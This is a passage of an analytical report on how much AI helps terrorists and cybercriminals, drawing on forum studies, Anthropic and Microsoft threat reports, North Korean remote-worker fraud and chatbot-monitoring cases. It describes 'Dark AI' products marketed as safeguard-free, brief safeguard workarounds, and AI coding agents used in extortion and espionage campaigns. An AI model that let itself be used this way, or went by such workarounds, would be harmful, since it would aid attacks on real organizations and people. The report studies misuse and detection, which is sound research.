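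The claim that AI brings efficiency rather than new capability is the best supported, because former members mostly described getting answers faster. The evidence is also consistent with the preference for cheap and familiar tools, since the factions used ordinary commercial assistants for ordinary problems.

The warning about false affordances is harder to judge. According to The Decoder, ISWAP fighters were trying to copy a film when they attempted the fatal motorcycle jumps. AI advice may have made the idea look more practical than it was, but nobody knows what the fighters would have done without it.

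The interviews are not enough to answer the question for people acting alone, because Boko Haram had trainers, specialists and somewhere to practise, while the teenager in Vienna had only a chatbot. For lone attackers, the sceptics' view still fits the public cases, although those cases are few and mostly involve attacks that needed little skill.

### Informants and chat records

A plotter who looks for a human expert may contact an undercover police officer by mistake. In many American terrorism prosecutions, the supposed accomplice was an FBI informant or undercover agent. Someone who asks a chat assistant the same questions avoids that risk but leaves a written record with a company. DW quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings "increasingly document chat logs" in which suspects asked for instructions, validation or justifications for an attack.

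An informant can ask questions, judge how serious a suspect is, and alert the police in time to stop an attack, but defendants often argue that the informant gave them the idea. A chat log preserves exactly what the suspect wrote. However, investigators can't ask it questions, and fantasies may look much like plans. The Vienna logs contained a great deal of violent talk but no imminent plot.

A log also can't help prevent an attack unless someone reads it and acts. In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's chats beforehand but, in Broekaert and Clarke's judgement, failed to act on them appropriately. In April, the start-up Throughline announced a feature for OpenAI that would direct users who show signs of radicalization to human and chatbot support. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that the shooting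 may have prompted this. DW reported in July that the province would sue OpenAI for not reporting the chats.

Acting on flagged chats is difficult because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. Its detection system flags 90 of them, but also one in every thousand other users. That adds about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. These invented figures show why a company cannot simply report every flag to the police. Informants usually avoid this problem because they meet people the police already have some reason to suspect.

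Using chatbots in place of human contacts could make attackers easier or harder to catch, depending on what they would have done otherwise. Some would have written to a virtual planner or a stranger on a forum. When they ask a chatbot instead, the police lose a chance to intercept the message or answer it themselves. Others would have told nobody, so their conversations with a chatbot create evidence that would not otherwise exist. Published cases cannot show which group is larger, because people who told nobody and were never caught do not appear in any record.

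## Forum data and company reports: AI and skill in cybercrime

Cybercriminals are easier to study than most clandestine groups because many of them trade and talk on internet forums that anyone can join. AI companies can also read some of what cybercriminals ask their assistants, a check that the interviews in Nigeria lacked. These two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Researchers who read the forums find that AI has done little for beginners, while Anthropic describes people with few skills using AI to do work that used to take years of training.

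### A trade that already sells its skills

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime came to need less personal skill. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled people built their own tools and broke into systems themselves. As more people came online, the scene began to resemble a craft, with beginners using tools others had written and slowly learning how they worked.

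Cybercrime tools were hard to use, so their makers began charging for help with them. The makers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell access to the results, which criminologists call cybercrime-as-a-service. Groups now specialize in one step of a crime and sell it to others, and most cybercrime relies on ready-made code and templates.

A garage does something similar when it buys reconditioned gearboxes. The supplier's workers still need to know how to rebuild a gearbox, but the garage's apprentice only has to fit it, so the apprentice gains little from an AI assistant that explains rebuilding.

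In cybercrime, therefore, AI competes with services for sale as well as with experts. Suppose that 30 of 100 beginners succeed at some crime with a search engine, 45 with a chat assistant and 60 with a service they can buy. The assistant's uplift is 15 successes per 100 for beginners who cannot afford the service and zero for those who can, unless the assistant also helps them use the service.

Hughes and colleagues think technical skill matters only marginally to whether a cybercrime business succeeds. Dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and collecting money usually limits growth. Most new technical methods come from universities, security companies and governments rather than the underground. An assistant that writes code may therefore replace experts whom many offenders no longer needed.

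### What the forum study counted and read

Before looking at the data, Hughes and colleagues described two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science fiction series, AI agents do so much of a gang's work that one person could run the whole business. In "vibercrime", AI makes coding and routine tasks somewhat easier, but the businesses stay much the same. That name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write it.

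The researchers used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

Far fewer than the full 97,895 threads are about AI. The search words included "model" and "prompt", and a single match anywhere in a thread was enough to include all of it. When the researchers used software to sort the threads by topic, only 11 of 122 topics concerned AI, and none of the 11 drew more than 100 threads in any month. The software also missed some relevant threads. It assigned no topic to 44 percent of the threads on one site's AI-themed boards.

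Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across the topics, and an AI model chose the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about vibe coding. About a fifth of the model's choices were irrelevant. The researchers found that its selection alone would have been misleading, because it overrepresented coding and missed more common uses of AI that appeared in the random samples. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions, so they are less likely to have overlooked something common.

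### Who found AI useful

Many early discussions concerned "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards and trained for crime. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products to learn or to build working tools. The apparent developers of one much-reported product conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". (The researchers altered all quotations to protect the people who wrote them.)

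*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines more than 160 forum conversations collected over seven months. According to Hughes and colleagues, it too found very little successful use of custom-made criminal AI. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that many of the products in that study resold access to mainstream models and that buyers complained about their quality. Beginners who bought these products were therefore often paying extra for a mainstream model.

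People who could already program got more from AI. They used it as they had used search engines and reference sheets, to look up errors and write routine code, often for lawful jobs or hobbies. Several said a user has to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. Experienced members often mocked less skilled ones who posted tools they had made with AI. Ready-made scripts still dominated the market for criminal tools.

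Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people misjudge their own productivity and that those who succeed may keep quiet. But they argue that real success would have left traces, because sellers want to advertise it and members gain status by showing off a method that works. This inference is reasonable for the forums, since the researchers did find many such posts where AI was changing the business.

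Those posts mostly came from low-paying businesses that already depended on automation, such as websites built to collect advertising money, fake social media accounts and romance fraud. AI could produce text and pictures in bulk, but users still did a lot of editing and checking. Some complained that everyone else was using AI the same way and that returns were falling. In romance fraud, some thought that contact with a real person was becoming more valuable because chatbots were so common.

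A study of the dark-web forum Dread, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), finds a similar concentration. It divides fraud into six stages and places most of the AI discussion in the capability stage. Only eight of more than 1,000 AI-related events fall in the execution and extraction stages. The study concludes that its results "only partially" support the usual claim that AI lowers barriers to cybercrime. Offenders may write less openly about a fraud once it is under way, but that would not explain why they so rarely mention AI when they do write about those stages.

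### Company as well as knowledge

Newcomers also come to the forums to socialize. Hughes and colleagues argue that learning cybercrime is a social process, in which beginners value friends and a place in hacker culture as much as the skills. Members objected when others posted chatbot-written text and when forum owners added chatbots to their sites, and one user called forums "inherently human".

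An assistant can explain a concept, but it cannot give a beginner a reputation that other members recognize. Giving someone a reputation is close to vouching for them, and AI has not taken over vouching in any of the other evidence either. The finding probably applies best to hobbyists, because people who already belong to a group or only want money have less need for a forum's company.

Some forum members worried that AI would weaken their skills. One had used it to save time on simple, repetitive code, then decided that writing such code had kept their skills sharp. In Benkard's formula for forgetting, this counts as less practice. Others thought AI was worth using only for people who had already learnt to program, a view that also protects the status of those who had.

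### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. The first 97,895 threads had accumulated over about 37 months, and the next 77,395 over seven. The monthly rate rose fourfold, although some of the new matches are probably older threads in which somebody has since mentioned AI.

From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as software companies were doing. They used it mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Some members also used AI agents, mainly for maintenance and running fake accounts. AI help became normal on forums that cared less about the craft of coding but remained controversial on the others.

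The main finding about skill did not change. Beginners often complained that they could not get anything useful from the tools, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people who already had skills were using AI coding effectively. This part of the study is weaker than the first because an AI model picked out 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read. In the earlier data, they had found the same kind of selection misleading when used alone.

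In 2026, people often announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they could not make money from it. AI had evidently helped some of them build something, but building was already an easy step and had not been holding them back.

Forum members also reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. If AI is the reason, it is replacing some programmers even though beginners cannot do those programmers' work. A criminal group would then pay less for a specialist, but its own members would be no more skilled. Hughes and colleagues add that layoffs could push skilled developers into crime, and that this may be AI's most important effect on cybercrime. Experts would then be easier to replace because more of them would be looking for work.

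### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea sends people abroad to earn money as remote IT workers for foreign companies, which do not know whom they are hiring. The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* cites a multinational sanctions-monitoring team's estimate that 1,000 to 2,000 of them work overseas, mostly in China, and that they earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. Most of their units reportedly answer to a state intelligence agency.

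Such workers used to train for years at institutions like Kim Il Sung University. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) suggests that this training limited how many workers the state could send out, and concludes that Claude and other models have "effectively removed this constraint". It describes workers who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without help, yet passed interviews and kept engineering jobs.

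About 80 percent of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with holding a job. By type of task, 61 percent was for building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 percent for other programming, and 10 percent for preparing for interviews. They also asked about everyday English and office customs.

If Anthropic is right, this is the strongest published case of AI replacing an organization's training. But the company inferred the workers' lack of skill from their questions and could not test what they would have done without Claude. Experienced programmers also ask simple questions about unfamiliar tools. People who need help with everything send more requests, so a company that studies requests will see more of the weakest workers.

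Governments describe North Korean IT workers as more capable than Anthropic's report does. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, a joint warning on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), is dated 31 July 2026, almost a year after Anthropic's report. It describes the workers as people who "often possess high-level skills" and often work in teams, so the person an employer deals with may change with the time of day. The governments agree that the workers use AI, including to write convincing messages in other languages.

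Both descriptions could be accurate. North Korea may still send its trained people and use AI to add others it would once have rejected. A skilled team member could check the weaker members' work and so support more people, as in Garicano's model. The constraint would be looser, but the state would still need some trained workers.

According to the alert, the workers also increasingly use third parties to take part in job interviews and even to meet employers in person to win their trust. Claude can help a worker prepare an answer, but the programme still needs people to vouch for its workers.

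Other companies confirm that North Korean IT workers rely on AI, but not that they lack skill. OODA Loop's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* reports that banned accounts had used ChatGPT throughout the process, including for coding assignments. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) reports that the workers have used AI since 2024 and emphasizes the scale and sophistication of their operations. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes AI as a way to sustain large operations at low cost. Fully trained workers could also benefit from AI in these ways.

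The North Korean workers' jobs suit an AI assistant unusually well. Most of the work is ordinary software development that an honest employee might do, so an assistant has little reason to refuse. Employers review the code, so a worker soon finds out whether an answer was good, as the customer support agents did. AI can also add much more for these workers than for the forum members, who could buy ready-made scripts instead of learning. No script can do these jobs, so without AI the workers would need years of training.

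### A ransomware seller and some skilled offenders

The same report from Anthropic describes a British seller of ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. The seller had advertised it on criminal forums, including Dread, since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged the products capable but found that the seller seemed unable to build or fix the difficult parts without Claude.

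This contradicts the general finding of Hughes and colleagues, who saw no serious malicious software for sale that used AI in a meaningful way. The products that sellers said AI had helped to write were mostly trivial. The seller may be a rare exception. Forum readers could also have missed the case, because only the AI company could see that an assistant did the hard parts, and a seller has no reason to tell customers.

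AI help matters more when it goes to a seller than to an ordinary user, because one person whom AI has made competent can supply many buyers who have no skill. The effect is smaller when there are already many sellers, since buyers who could choose among several similar products gain little from one more, except perhaps a lower price.

The report also describes skilled users. A Russian-speaking malware developer understood the technical background well but relied on Claude to write the code. A Chinese group with expertise in several fields used it in almost every phase of a nine-month campaign. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a data theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month. That person had given the agent written guidance on preferred methods, which suggests prior knowledge. Anthropic concluded that a single operator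 can now have the impact of a whole team.

### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth.

Anthropic's investigators can observe what an attacker did with AI, but with no comparison group, they have to estimate what the same person would have done without it. The three measures also don't capture skill. An expert who works ten times as fast with AI has gained speed, but AI hasn't replaced anyone's knowledge.

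The company reports gains for very different people:

- A lone French-speaking hacktivist, meaning someone who hacks for political reasons, pursued 42 political parties, media outlets and related organizations in Europe, and got into at least 14.
- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole data from several companies. One theft took only hours from first access.
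- Operators linked to Russian espionage automated much of their work and stepped in mainly to adjust the system.
- A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates studying computing, targeted about 50 organizations.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best evidence is its finding that the criminals often did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI. The hacktivist and the students are harder to interpret, because Anthropic does not establish how well the hacktivist could program beforehand, and one of the students had already interned at a security company. The students resemble the partly trained people whom some critics of the Active Site trial expect to gain most from AI.

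People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. Anthropic notes that some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, whereas AI hardly appeared in the later stages of fraud on Dread. The two studies cover different crimes, so their stages do not correspond exactly. Anthropic also included only accounts with enough detail to assess, which probably over-represents people who used AI for long and complicated work.

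The analysis suggests that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. Anthropic thinks the difference is now orchestration, the ability to get AI systems to carry out a whole operation together. This would be a new kind of expertise, closer to managing staff than to programming. If few people have it, groups will depend on those who do.

### Cases where AI did part of the job

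The September report also covers weapons cases. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, with separate copies writing, researching and reviewing. The cell's field test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working device. Anthropic also found that the actors in its weapons cases already had expertise with their hardware, so AI did the work of only some of the specialists the cell needed.

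In April 2026, a Chinese company ran dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It still recruited real people, about one for every three AI characters, for live video calls and other contact that would convince users. The forum members Hughes and colleagues studied had also concluded that AI could supply the conversation but a person was more useful for gaining trust.

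The company rated each propaganda operation on an established scale of how far material spreads beyond the operation's own network. Most of the material drew little or no genuine response, and it reached the widest real audiences where state media distributed it. AI had replaced writers and some office staff, but it had not provided an audience to groups that lacked one.

### Selected cases and ordinary offenders

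Forum studies and company reports conflict partly because they cover different offenders. Suppose 10,000 offenders use AI and it transforms the work of 20. Someone who reads posts by 3,000 of the 10,000, chosen at random, would expect to find six of the 20 if all 20 wrote about the change, and fewer than one if only one in ten did. An AI company that looks for the most serious cases might find and publish all 20, and both accounts would be accurate.

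Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that open forums exclude closed groups and people who talk only in private, and that some communities may have moved to other platforms, so their study is poor evidence about the few offenders who benefit most from AI. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse", so its reports cannot show what share of offenders benefit.

Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and the most capable attackers may prefer other models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Its reports may therefore understate what those attackers do, even while they overstate what attackers commonly do.

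Anthropic also benefits from striking cases, which make its models seem powerful and its investigators vigilant. Hughes and colleagues warn that companies in this position have a reason to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting that the attacks described in an earlier Anthropic report, on AI-assisted espionage, often failed. But admitting that criminals used Claude is embarrassing, and the September report does not always claim large gains. In one of its biology cases, the company judged that its weaker models had given mostly clerical help.

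Hughes and colleagues also have a standpoint. They call their paper critical, are openly sceptical of AI hype, and advise policymakers not to panic. Their finding that safeguards work better than expected is more credible because it goes against that scepticism. Ways around the safeguards became hard to find after 2024 and usually lasted a week or less.

The forum study and Anthropic's September report cover overlapping periods, so timing does not fully explain why they conflict. The study's main sample ends just as the report's period begins, but its added sample covers most of the same months. Beginners were still complaining on the forums while the hacktivist was at work.

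### Differences in the work itself

Other differences would remain even if both methods were perfect. Anthropic's leading cases used agents that carried out tasks, while forum members mostly used AI to write text or code that they then had to put to use themselves. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that these two kinds of AI help different people. Agents also need more computing power. Many forum members ran into usage limits and looked for cheap accounts, while several of the attackers in the September report used access stolen from paying customers.

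The two groups also had different goals. Many forum members wanted to make easy money in markets that were already crowded, where better code did little for them. The espionage operators wanted particular information from particular organizations, and a shortage of skilled labour had limited that work. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of AI finding a new security flaw, but Anthropic reports that the Chinese-speaking group found several. The two accounts probably differ because they describe different people, since such flaws are worth more to a group that plans to use them quietly than to a forum member seeking status.

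North Korea's programme differs most from the forums because it chooses its workers and gives them the same kind of job for months. A forum beginner has to find a purpose, judge the AI's answers alone and carry on without pay, and many probably give up. Some of what looks like AI replacing skill may therefore be management compensating for workers' lack of skill. An armed group with commanders and a steady task is organised more like the North Korean programme, but much of what it needs from specialists is physical work, which an AI assistant cannot do.

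Neither the forum posts nor the company records show what the same person could do without AI. Anthropic created a partial test when it closed the accounts it had linked to the North Korean workers. If those workers depended on Claude as completely as Anthropic believes, they should have struggled at work until they found another assistant, and their employers' records would show missed deadlines and rejected code.
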